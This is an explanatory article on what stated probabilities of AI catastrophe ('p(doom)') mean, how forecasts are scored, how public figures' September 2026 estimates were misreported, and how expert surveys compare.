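# Stated Odds of Good and Catastrophic AI Futures: What They Mean and Why They Are Hard to Test

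## What does it mean to give a probability for an AI catastrophe?

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or humanity's permanent loss of control over its own future. The notation comes from mathematics, where P(A) is the probability of an event A. Researchers, company executives and journalists share these numbers in interviews, surveys and social media posts, nearly always as percentages. Someone with "a p(doom) of 20%" believes such a catastrophe is 20% likely. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on the dangers of AI, list estimates from 0% to 99.9% and note that there is no standard method for producing one.

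The term p(doom) began as shorthand, and partly as a joke, in the rationalist community, a loose network of bloggers and forum users interested in reasoning and the long-run risks of technology. The programmer Tim Tyler used it in a forum comment in May 2009, probably for the first time. Tyler, a sceptic, asked why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), by which he meant the probability that the world would end from any cause. AI researchers later narrowed the term to doom through AI. The Cosmos Institute's essay *Not Even Wrong* dates the term's wider fame to 2023, when researchers signed an open letter about the threat from AI development. By June 2025 the news site Axios was explaining p(doom) to general readers, in *Behind the Curtain* (2025), as the probability that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, destroys humanity. In September 2026 researchers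 at the AI company Anthropic publicly warned of human extinction, and millions of people then learned that specialists routinely put odds on it, according to Axios's *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the economist and columnist Tim Harford called the term "suddenly mainstream".

Inside an AI laboratory, Axios observed, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside compare it with the risks of planes, drugs and nuclear reactors, where almost nobody would tolerate a one-in-ten chance of disaster. An airline passenger who hears "10%" thinks of a failure rate that engineers have calculated from recorded failures, whereas the researcher has no such count and is reporting how strongly she believes something. Both are accepted meanings of "probability."

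### Frequencies and degrees of belief

In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt went through parish death records and found that roughly 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. The Cosmos Institute uses his figure as its example of a probability that anyone can check. The figure is a frequency, the number of cases in which something happened divided by the number in which it could have happened. Graunt's London children form a reference class, the set of past cases whose frequency is applied to a new case. Coin tosses and decaying atoms provide much larger reference classes.

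On this understanding, a probability is a frequency across repeated cases, so it can't be calculated for an event that has never happened and can happen only once. AI has never caused an existential catastrophe, and the wider classes people propose instead, such as the extinctions of other species, are open to dispute.

Subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly a person believes something. Its modern form owes most to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who was arguing against the economist John Maynard Keynes. Keynes held that logic determines how strongly a body of evidence supports a hypothesis, regardless of who weighs it. Ramsey replied that he could not discern these logical relations and that other people disagreed about them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Interpretations of Probability*. In *Truth and probability* (1931), written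 in 1926 and published after his death, Ramsey instead measured degrees of belief by something observable, the odds a person accepts on bets. He also gave axioms about choice which imply that these degrees obey the ordinary laws of probability.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently reached much the same definition, and his version is easier to work with. It can be illustrated with a ticket that pays €1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it stays dry. A person's probability of rain is the price at which she would as willingly buy the ticket as sell it, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 0.7. Because she must be ready to take either side, she gains nothing by naming a price above or below what she thinks the ticket is worth. Prices that break the laws of probability also cost her money. If she pays 70 cents for the rain ticket and 40 cents for one that pays €1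 if it stays dry, she has spent €1.10 on a pair that will return exactly €1 whether or not it rains.

A person can give a probability without a history of similar cases. AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?* gives the example of a spectator who thinks team A has a 20% chance of winning a match. She might accept odds of 4 to 1 against team A, even if the two teams have never met. At those odds she risks 4 units on A's defeat to gain 1, so her expected gain is (0.8 × 1) − (0.2 × 4) = 0 and she is indifferent to betting. A p(doom) of 20% is the same kind of number. The speaker does not mean that doom has followed in a fifth of past cases, or that she has a formal model that yields exactly 20%. AISafety.info adds that such figures may change with whatever the speaker is thinking about, even when she has learned nothing new.

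A one-off event can therefore have a subjective probability even though it has no measured frequency. The betting definition is hard to apply to extinction, however, because no winner would be left to collect. *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes the more general point that a bet on an event nobody can verify cannot reveal a person's probability for it, and that the betting definition is to that extent incomplete. The person may still believe with some strength that the event will happen.

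The usual argument for putting a number on such a personal estimate is that words hide disagreement. AISafety.info points out that one person who says "I'm optimistic" may mean a p(doom) below 1%, while another may mean one below 20%. It gives the example of Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. When asked for her p(doom), Khan answered that she was an optimist. The interviewer suggested that this meant 0%, and she said it was more like 15%.

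### The other boxes

A p(doom) covers only one end of the range of possible futures. The whole range can be divided into five categories: extremely good, good, neutral, bad and extremely bad. The extremely good category would include a future in which AI brings a rapid and lasting rise in human welfare. The extremely bad category includes extinction, where no humans are left, and disempowerment, where humans survive but permanently lose control of their future.

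"Catastrophe", without the word "existential", means a very large loss that humanity survives. Each study sets its own threshold for it. Grey and Segerie set theirs at harm that affects about 10% of the world's population, and one of their historical examples is the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe's population. A catastrophe of that size does not necessarily put the future as a whole in the last category, because humanity could still recover.

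People who give a probability of AI catastrophe do not all mean the same outcome. Some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society, as Scribner (2026) notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Time frames and conditions also vary. The possible meanings Isaac King lists in *Stop talking about p(doom)* include AI killing everyone within 5 to 10 years, AI killing everyone within 80 to 200 years, and everyone dying shortly after superintelligence arrives, given that it does arrive.

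Even two people who agree on every definition can share a p(doom) and disagree about nearly everything else. The figures below are invented.

| Future | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 60% | 2% | 70% |
| Good | 20% | 8% | 8% |
| Neutral | 7% | 20% | 1% |
| Bad | 3% | 60% | 1% |
| Extremely bad | 10% | 10% | 20% |

Anna and Ben would both answer "10%" if asked for the probability of an extremely bad AI future. But Anna gives 80% to a benign outcome, meaning an AI future that is good on balance, and Ben gives it 10%. Suppose both learn that the extremely bad outcome will not happen. Each must then scale up the probabilities of the other four outcomes, which total 90%, so that they total 100%. Anna's probability of a benign outcome rises to 80/90, or about 89%. Ben's rises to 10/90, or about 11%, so he still puts about 89% on futures that are not benign.

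Subtracting a p(doom) from 100% therefore does not give the chance that AI turns out well. Ranking people by p(doom) also does not reliably show who is more optimistic. Clara's figure is twice Anna's or Ben's, but she thinks a benign outcome is 78% likely. Whether she or Ben is more pessimistic depends on how much worse an extremely bad future is than a bad one, which is a value judgment that cannot be made from the percentages.

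Having no idea what will happen does not translate into any particular p(doom). A reader who spreads her belief evenly over the five boxes gives each one 20%, but if she had drawn only two, doom and everything else, the same reasoning would give doom 50%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the general problem with a factory that makes cubes whose sides measure anything up to one foot. The probability that the next cube has a side shorter than half a foot is 1/2 if belief is spread evenly over side lengths, 1/4 if it is spread over face areas (a half-foot side gives a face of a quarter of a square foot), and 1/8 if it is spread over volumes. Philosophers still argue over what to conclude, and some hold that a person in complete ignorance should give a range of probabilities, or none at all.

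### How forecasters grade a probability

Even if a subjective probability is a report of belief, it can be a good or bad guide to events, and forecasters have developed ways to tell which. Testing a forecast first requires a question with a definite answer. Harford describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that many expert forecasters are too vague to be held to account. For example, the forecast that a country "may soon be facing a currency crisis" leaves both "soon" and "currency crisis" undefined. Tetlock's remedy was to tie the forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline, and wait. A question resolves when it receives a yes or no answer under criteria fixed in advance. "Will the gauge at the city's airport record at least one millimetre of rain tomorrow?" resolves at midnight tomorrow. Harford notes that waiting is not a fully satisfactory way to test a forecast that all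 humans will die.

Once many questions have resolved, we can check a forecaster's calibration, which is how closely her stated probabilities match how often the events happened. If she is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events she gives 10% will happen, and about seven in ten of those she gives 70%. These frequencies describe the forecaster. According to the Cosmos Institute, calibration is a property of a forecaster's policy as a whole, not of any single estimate.

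Calibration alone is a weak standard. Suppose it rains on five days out of ten. One forecaster says 50% every morning, and he is perfectly calibrated because it rains on half of those days. A second says 80% before each wet day and 20% before each dry one. She is poorly calibrated, because it rained every time she said 80% and never when she said 20%. But her forecasts were closer to the truth on all ten days, and most people would prefer them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records this as a known objection to judging beliefs by calibration.

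A scoring rule avoids the difficulty by grading each forecast against what happened. The American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known one in 1950. The Brier score is

(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. It works as a penalty, so lower is better. Take a forecast of 70% for rain. If it rains, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it stays dry, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Over the ten days above, the man who always said 50% averages 0.25 and the woman with the poor calibration averages 0.04.

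The logarithmic score takes the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever in fact happened, and is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. The same 70% forecast earns −ln(0.7) = 0.36 if it rains and −ln(0.3) = 1.20 if it does not. Lower is again better. (Some writers leave out the minus sign, and then higher is better.)

Both are proper scoring rules. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster expects the best score by reporting what she believes. For the Brier score the proof takes three lines. Let *p* be the forecaster's real probability of rain and *q* the number she reports. By her own lights it will rain with probability *p*, for a score of (1 − *q*)², and stay dry with probability 1 − *p*, for a score of *q*². Her expected score is therefore

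*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²
= *p* − 2*pq* + *q*²
= (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Her report does not affect the second term, *p*(1 − *p*). The first term is a square, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when *q* = *p*. Any other report raises her expected penalty. The table shows this for a forecaster who believes rain is 70% likely.

| Reported chance of rain | Brier score if wet | Brier score if dry | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
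|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | infinite |

Some reasonable-looking formulas lack this property. Suppose the penalty were the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, without the square. The same forecaster would then expect a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 if she honestly reported 70%, but only 0.3 if she claimed that rain was certain, so she would do best to exaggerate.

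The two proper rules treat very small probabilities differently. If a forecaster says 1% and the event happens, her Brier score is 0.980 and her logarithmic score is 4.6. Had she said 0.1%, her Brier score would be hardly any worse, at 0.998, but her logarithmic score would be 6.9. Had she said zero, the Brier penalty would be 1 and the logarithmic penalty infinite. So if someone puts p(doom) at exactly 0% and the catastrophe happens, no number of later successes could repair their logarithmic score.

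## What are public figures estimating when they state their odds?

A forecast cannot be scored without a definite event and a deadline, and many public statements about AI doom lack one or both. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave both when he posted his odds in September 2026. Within days, several news outlets had changed the deadline, and some had credited his number to someone else.

### The posts of September 2026

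On Tuesday 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage when a model learns general patterns from enormous amounts of text. In a post on X, he said both companies were racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives" (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). He also claimed that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). Coxon gave no percentage for this, and he was describing what his colleagues believed.

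Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, replied within hours. He agreed with Coxon that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. The Hindustan Times article *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'* also reported that he thought the risk from present models was low, but was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors.

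On 9 September, the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning, about Hubinger's figure. Hinton called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate". Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Anthropic's future founder Dario Amodei, gave no number but warned of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

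Coxon and Hubinger both used the word "decade", but in different senses. Hubinger's "next decade" runs to September 2036, while Coxon's "end of the decade" falls in 2029 or 2030, depending on how one counts. CBS News distinguished the two timeframes, as did Tom's Hardware in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* gave Hubinger's timeframe correctly in the body but as "this decade" in the summary at the top. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, the data journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026) quoted Hubinger word for word, then a few lines later restated his claim as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030".

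Some writers also confused the two men's claims. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combines Hubinger's 10% with Coxon's 2030 deadline and attributes both to Coxon, although the article itself attributes the percentage correctly. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, attributed Hubinger's ten-year window to Coxon. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), attributed both Hubinger's percentage and his ten-year window to Coxon.

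In *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, Maxwell (2026) also changed Hubinger's "more than 10%" to "10%" and added that the danger applied "without proper safeguards", a condition Hubinger had not attached to his figure.

### Five elements of a stated probability

A complete statement of odds has five parts: the event, the deadline, the condition, whose view the number expresses, and the form of the number.

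*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes the irreversible collapse of civilisation from both extinction and permanent disempowerment. A speaker's probability for extinction alone cannot be higher than her probability that at least one of the three happens. Hubinger specified extinction, but his word "could" is slightly ambiguous. His post most naturally means that there is a greater than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone. Taken literally, it might make the weaker claim that there is a greater than 10% chance that AI will become able to do so.

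The condition matters because many people fear only AI that does not exist yet. Let *S* stand for the arrival of superintelligence before the deadline. Then

P(doom) = P(*S*) × P(doom given *S*) + P(no *S*) × P(doom given no *S*)

Suppose one researcher is 95% sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, but gives only a 20% chance that anybody builds it within ten years. If she sees no other danger, her p(doom) for the period is 0.20 × 0.95 = 19%. Another researcher is certain that superintelligence will arrive within the decade and gives a 19% chance that it would kill everyone. He has the same p(doom), though he is far more hopeful about alignment.

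Stated odds can also be conditional on safety work. Maxwell's wording suggests that Hubinger's 10% applies only to a world without proper safeguards. If so, and if there were an even chance that effective safeguards would remove the danger, the overall probability would be 5%.

A speaker may also be reporting either an independent impression, which is what she concludes from the arguments as she sees them, or an all-things-considered estimate, which also takes account of what other informed people think. Suppose a researcher's own reasoning leads her to 50%, and one colleague she respects says 1%. The plain average is 25.5%. If she averages the odds instead (multiplying 1 to 1 by 1 to 99 and taking the square root), she gets about 1 to 10, or 9%. Her listeners cannot work back from either figure to her own view. If they average her published number with her colleague's, they count the colleague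 twice.

A public figure may state odds as a single number, a range or a bound. Hubinger gave a lower bound, so his statement fits a belief of 90% as well as one of 11%. Shendruk lists OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at "greater than 0%", which rules out only a probability of zero.

| Speaker | Event | Deadline | Condition | Whose view | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None stated; he fears superintelligence, not present models | His own ("personally") | Lower bound, over 10% |
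| Geoffrey Hinton, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None stated | His verdict on another person's figure | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| Elon Musk, head of Tesla and SpaceX | AI takeover, or simply "doom" | None reported | None reported | Unclear | 10–20%, about 20% or 10–30%, depending on the report |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | None reported | None reported | Unclear | Range, 10–25% |
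| Yoshua Bengio, Turing Award winner, March 2026 | AI evades human control | "On the horizon" | Developers deploy dangerous models | His own | No number |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Everyone dies | None | Someone builds superhuman AI with present methods | His own | Near-certainty |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | "Doom" | None reported | None reported | His own | A comparison: less likely than nuclear holocaust |
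| Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, September 2026 | AI destroys the world | 2030 | None reported | His own | Point, 0% |
| Lina Khan, former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission | "Doom" | None reported | None reported | Her own | Point, about 15% |

The rows for Musk and Amodei rest on journalists' summaries, which disagree. Scribner puts Musk at around 20% and Shendruk at 10–30%, while Hinton once cited Musk's figure as 10–20%. Scribner describes Amodei's 10–25% as the chance of a "catastrophic outcome", while International Business Times describes it as the chance of a civilisational catastrophe. Shendruk lists Amodei's range as p(doom), defined as the chance of extinction. A civilisational catastrophe may leave survivors, so his probability of extinction could be much lower than 10%.

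Yudkowsky's position is conditional, as in the title of his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Shendruk lists him at above 95%. That figure is his forecast for the world only if he also thinks someone will very likely build it. He campaigns for governments to prevent this, and if they did, his unconditional probability would fall even though the book's argument would not change.

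Bengio told Canada's House of Commons in March 2026 that developers should not deploy models that could evade human control. He has also called the present course "playing Russian roulette with humanity", but he does not put the odds at one in six in the remarks that International Business Times collected. LeCun's comparison does not give a number either, because it depends on the probability of nuclear holocaust. He says that any guess about p(doom) is a wild one. At the other end from LeCun, the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, according to Scribner.

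### Hinton's ten to twenty per cent

Hinton has given similar figures for several different events. *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, from the Chinese technology site DoNews, reports that he put the chance of AI destroying humanity at about 10% in 2023 and has since moved to 10–20%. In an interview that Fortune reported, he gave 10–20% as the chance that AI systems "will take over". An article in Fortune (2026) gave the same range for human extinction within 30 years. In September 2026, NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* gave the range as the chance of "catastrophic harm".

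These figures are hard to reconcile as separate careful estimates. People could survive an AI takeover, so extinction should be less likely than takeover unless Hinton thinks survival would be almost impossible afterwards. "Catastrophic harm" is broader than either. Hinton himself said on CNN in August 2026 that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". In the interview about takeover, he gave much wider limits, very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%. He holds those limits more firmly than the narrow range that reporters usually attribute to him.

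The *Newsnight* exchange is also weaker evidence of Hinton's own estimate than its headlines suggest. The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, supplied both the number and the decade when she asked whether he, too, put the odds of AI wiping out humanity within ten years above 10%, according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*. He might have found 5% or 25% just as reasonable. He did call 1% "very foolish", but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*.

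One possible explanation for Hinton's range is that he believes the danger is greater but lowers his public figure out of respect for colleagues who worry less. In an interview with the podcast host Steven Bartlett, transcribed on The Singju Post, Hinton said that his friend LeCun thinks people will always stay in control of AI and that Yudkowsky is confident it would wipe everyone out. He called both positions extreme and said that if he had to bet, the probability was in between. He added that he often says 10–20%, but "that's just gut".

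So Hinton takes other people's opinions into account, and his public number is at least partly an all-things-considered estimate. But his answer does not show that he lowered his number. He was placing his estimate between one that was much lower and another that was much higher, and he could have said the same if he had started at 5% and moved up.

### From a decade to a year

Deadlines as different as 2030, 2036 and "30 years" are easier to compare as annual rates. Let *r* be the probability of doom in any one year, given that it has not happened before, and suppose that *r* never changes. Humanity survives ten years with probability (1 − *r*)¹⁰. For a p(doom) of 10% over the decade,

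(1 − *r*)¹⁰ = 0.90
*r* = 1 − 0.90^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105

or about 1.05% a year. This is slightly more than a tenth of 10%, because the risk in each later year applies only if humanity has survived the earlier ones.

If three years pass without a catastrophe, the probability for the remaining seven years is 1 − 0.90^(7/10), or about 7.1%. A forecaster who said "10% within the next decade" in 2026 and repeats it in 2029 has changed her estimate by moving the deadline from 2036 to 2039.

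The same method shows how much the misreported deadline matters. From September 2026 to the end of 2030 is about 4.3 years.

| Statement | Annual rate | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% within ten years | 1.05% | 10% |
| 10% by the end of 2030 | 2.4% | 22% |
| 10% within 30 years | 0.35% | 3.5% |
| 20% within 30 years | 0.74% | 7.2% |
| 15% within a century | 0.16% | 1.6% |

A journalist who changed "within the next decade" to "by 2030" but kept the odds at 10% more than doubled the implied annual risk. At a constant rate, a 10% chance over ten years implies only about a 4.4% chance by the end of 2030.

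The table is also relevant to Hinton's change of mind about timing. 凤凰网 reported that he told *Newsnight* he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, later 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or fewer. If someone keeps saying 10% while the window shrinks from 30 years to ten, the implied annual risk triples.

A constant rate is convenient but probably misdescribes what Hubinger believes. If present models carry little risk and the danger comes from superintelligence, most of his 10% belongs in the later years. He would then give less than 4.4% for the period to 2030, and three years without a catastrophe would lower his estimate by less than the formula implies. If no catastrophe were possible before 2030, reaching 2030 safely would leave his estimate at 10%. AI progress during those years would also matter. He would have reason to lower his estimate if progress had stalled, and he might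 raise it if self-improving systems had arrived early.

### What an optimistic number claims

Huang's claim, a 0% chance that AI will destroy the world by 2030, has the shortest deadline in the table. It is compatible with Hubinger's number if all the danger lies between 2030 and 2036. But Huang disagrees with Hinton about more than timing. On the journalist Ezra Klein's podcast he called predictions like Hinton's harmful and said, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (Geo News, 2026) also reports Hinton's answer, that nobody can accurately calculate the risks of a technology that has never existed. That answer applies equally to 10% and 0%, since neither man can base his number on an observed frequency. A literal zero is the bolder claim, because no later evidence could change the mind of someone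 who truly held it. Huang may mean only that the risk is too small to worry about.

The Los Angeles Times reports two reasons that optimists give. The first is that people have usually adjusted in time to prevent the disasters that others predicted, as they did with the Y2K computer bug, and are now testing and monitoring AI. Hinton replies that if AI takes control there will be no second chance. His reply is reasonable because people often fixed earlier technologies after an accident, but it doesn't refute the optimists, since smaller AI failures may come first and give people something to learn from. The optimists' second reason is that even a very strong AI would need humans to build and control things in the physical world, so people could stop the most dangerous attempts. Hinton disputes this too, arguing that an AI could cause chaos "just by talking to people" and could design viruses.

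People can also express optimism by estimating the chance that things will go well, such as "80% good". This is a stronger claim than a p(doom) of 20%, because the other 80% can then include neutral futures and bad but not catastrophic ones. Someone who says "80% good" can have a p(doom) of at most 20%, and may put it near zero if she expects most failures to be mild.

The deadline works differently for good futures because extinction is permanent, while a good outcome may not last. A good year in 2031 does not rule out a disaster in 2040, so an estimate of "80% good" needs to specify how long the good outcome must last. If the risk of doom is a constant 10% per decade, humanity has a 0.9² = 81% chance of avoiding it for twenty years and a 0.9³ = 73% chance for thirty. Someone who accepted that rate could not also give 80% odds to a future that stays good for thirty years, even if she thought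 every future without doom would be excellent. To give those odds, she would have to believe that the danger falls after an early period, perhaps because researchers solve alignment.

An estimate of "80% good" also needs a stated condition. The speaker may be assuming that companies and governments will continue their safety work, or that they don't need to. "Good" needs a definition at least as much as "doom" does. People might disagree, for example, about whether a rich world with very high unemployment is good.

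Lina Khan called herself an optimist with a p(doom) of 15%, but she gave no deadline. Over a century, 15% works out to 0.16% a year, about a sixth of the annual rate in a forecast of 10% per decade. Over ten years, her estimate would be higher than that forecast. Her description also makes sense because she thinks doom is far less likely than not, and because 15% is moderate among people who publish such numbers. Shendruk's list, for example, includes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, at over 80%. "Optimist" may also describe what she expects in the remaining 85%, as it did for the invented forecaster Clara, who combined a high p(doom) with a high probability of a benign outcome.

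Hinton's outlook is similar. In autumn 2026 he told *The Guardian* that he does not consider himself a doomer and that AI could lead to "a wonderful future", the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV reported in *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*. He also said that humanity might have been better off never developing AI. Both remarks are compatible with his 10–20% estimate. Khan and Hinton could agree on the odds and still disagree about whether a one-in-ten chance of extinction is tolerable in exchange for a wonderful future, which is a question of values.

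### What the statements are for

Harford points out that people make forecasts for several purposes, including small talk, attention, reputation and better decisions. Public figures who state a p(doom) may have more than one of these purposes.

Hubinger presents his number as a sincere estimate ("we really do earnestly believe"), and some evidence supports him. He admitted in the same post that his employer had no plan to solve the problem, which would be an odd way to promote the company. Coxon, who insisted that the fear was "not a marketing stunt", left Anthropic shortly before its expected stock market flotation, when staying would probably have paid him well. He added that executives speak carefully to the press and express fear in private. Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to International Business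 Times. Outsiders cannot check private conversations, so this evidence depends on insiders' word.

Hinton uses his figures mainly as a warning. In October 2026, DoNews quoted him, in Chinese translation, as saying "I'm not predicting anything"; he wanted to convey that something extremely serious had a real chance of happening. In the same conversation he compared AI to a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, which nobody would board. Infobae's *El ‘padrino de la IA’ advierte sobre el desarrollo de esta tecnología* (2026) reports that he gives numbers to show that the risk is serious, and that "we don't know how serious". He also joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI (Constantin, 2026, *‘We're creating alien beings’*). A warning needs only a number above the risk that people will tolerate, so it matters little whether he says 10% or 20%. This may be why he has never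 tried to reconcile his figures for takeover, extinction and catastrophic harm.

Stating a p(doom) can also signal that someone belongs to a group. Harford writes of the "ritual exchange" of estimates, and Shendruk heads her list of famous names "Everyone who's anyone has a p(doom)". Their remarks make it plausible that people in the industry feel expected to have a number, but do not show that anyone has changed a number to fit in. If Coxon is right about executives, public figures may give lower numbers to sound respectable on television.

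Shendruk favours a less charitable explanation, that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does and benefits the people who profit from AI. The Los Angeles Times reports that cynics suspect the largest AI companies may want regulation that newer competitors would struggle to meet. Hinton, in turn, told NDTV that those who see no danger at all have "a large financial interest" in not slowing AI down, and that Huang wants to sell more chips.

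Suppose the worst of these suspicions is true, and a speaker would have named the same number whatever he believed. His statement then provides no evidence. In Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, a listener multiplies her earlier odds by the ratio

P(he says it, if the danger is great) / P(he says it, if the danger is small)

If a speaker would have said the same thing in either case, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the listener's odds don't change. Harford retells a story in which King Louis XI of France planned to execute his astrologer, but first asked the man to predict when he himself would die. The astrologer answered that he would die three days before the king. He had good reason to say this whether or not he could see the future, so Louis learned nothing from the answer about when either man would die.

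Bad motives can therefore make a statement worthless as evidence, but they don't make the opposite view more likely. If Hubinger had posted only to attract attention, 10% might still be too low. Huang would profit from complacency, but he could still be right about 2030. If they are sincere, we learn what they believe, but to find out how likely the event is, we would have to examine their reasons for expecting superintelligence within the decade and for thinking that people will or won't be able to control it.

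## How much does the number depend on who is asked and how?

Surveys avoid some of the problems with public statements. The organisers write down which event they are asking about, respondents usually answer anonymously, and nobody wins attention by naming a striking number. Yet medians have ranged from 0.38% to somewhere between 60% and 80% across surveys that asked different groups different questions.

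### The main surveys

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In autumn 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of question about the worst outcomes. In one, AI Impacts told respondents to assume that unaided machines would at some point be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it called "high-level machine intelligence". Respondents then divided 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity, much as the invented forecasters Anna, Ben and Clara did. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, and the mean was 9%.

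In the other kind of question, respondents gave a single probability. AI Impacts randomly assigned three versions of it. The most general asked how likely it was that further progress in AI would wipe out humanity or disempower it in a "similarly permanent and severe" way. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. In the second version, the cause was human inability to control advanced AI. The third kept the general wording but added a deadline of 100 years.

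AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024. The commentator Richard Hanania reports a lower quartile of 1%, a median of 10% and an upper quartile of 25% for extinction or extreme disempowerment, from a December 2024 survey that is evidently this one. One of the three 2023 versions of the question already had a median of 10%, so a difference in wording could account for the whole apparent doubling of the median since 2023.

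From June to October 2022, the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together experts on global risks with superforecasters, who are generalist forecasters with a record of high accuracy on short-range questions. Participants exchanged arguments and could earn money for persuading one another, but few changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Participants who gave higher odds for AI risks also tended to give higher odds for biological risks and nuclear weapon use. A person's figure for AI may therefore partly reflect how they judge grave risks in general.

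In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting of leading figures in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to publication, the median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. The question didn't mention AI, so these figures also cover nuclear war, pandemics and every other cause, although some reports have presented the result as a p(doom).

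A month later, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, and his audience answered the same survey before and after. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, used the general wording from 2023 but told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Among the 89 people whose two answers could be matched, the median was in the 40–60% bracket before the event and the 60–80% bracket afterwards.

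*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 AI risks for the next five years. If organisations and governments continued their existing practices, the experts gave 18 of these risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

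| Who answered, and when | Event | Deadline | Median (mean) | Difference from the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% (16.2%) | – |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through human inability to control AI | None | 10% (19.4%) | Narrower event |
| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | As in the first row | 100 years | 5% (14.4%) | Deadline |
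| 2,704 AI researchers, 2023 | "Extremely bad" effect of high-level machine intelligence | None | 5% (9%) | Event and condition |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or extreme disempowerment | None reported | 10% | Perhaps none |
| 29 AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 3% | Event and deadline |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | Event and deadline |
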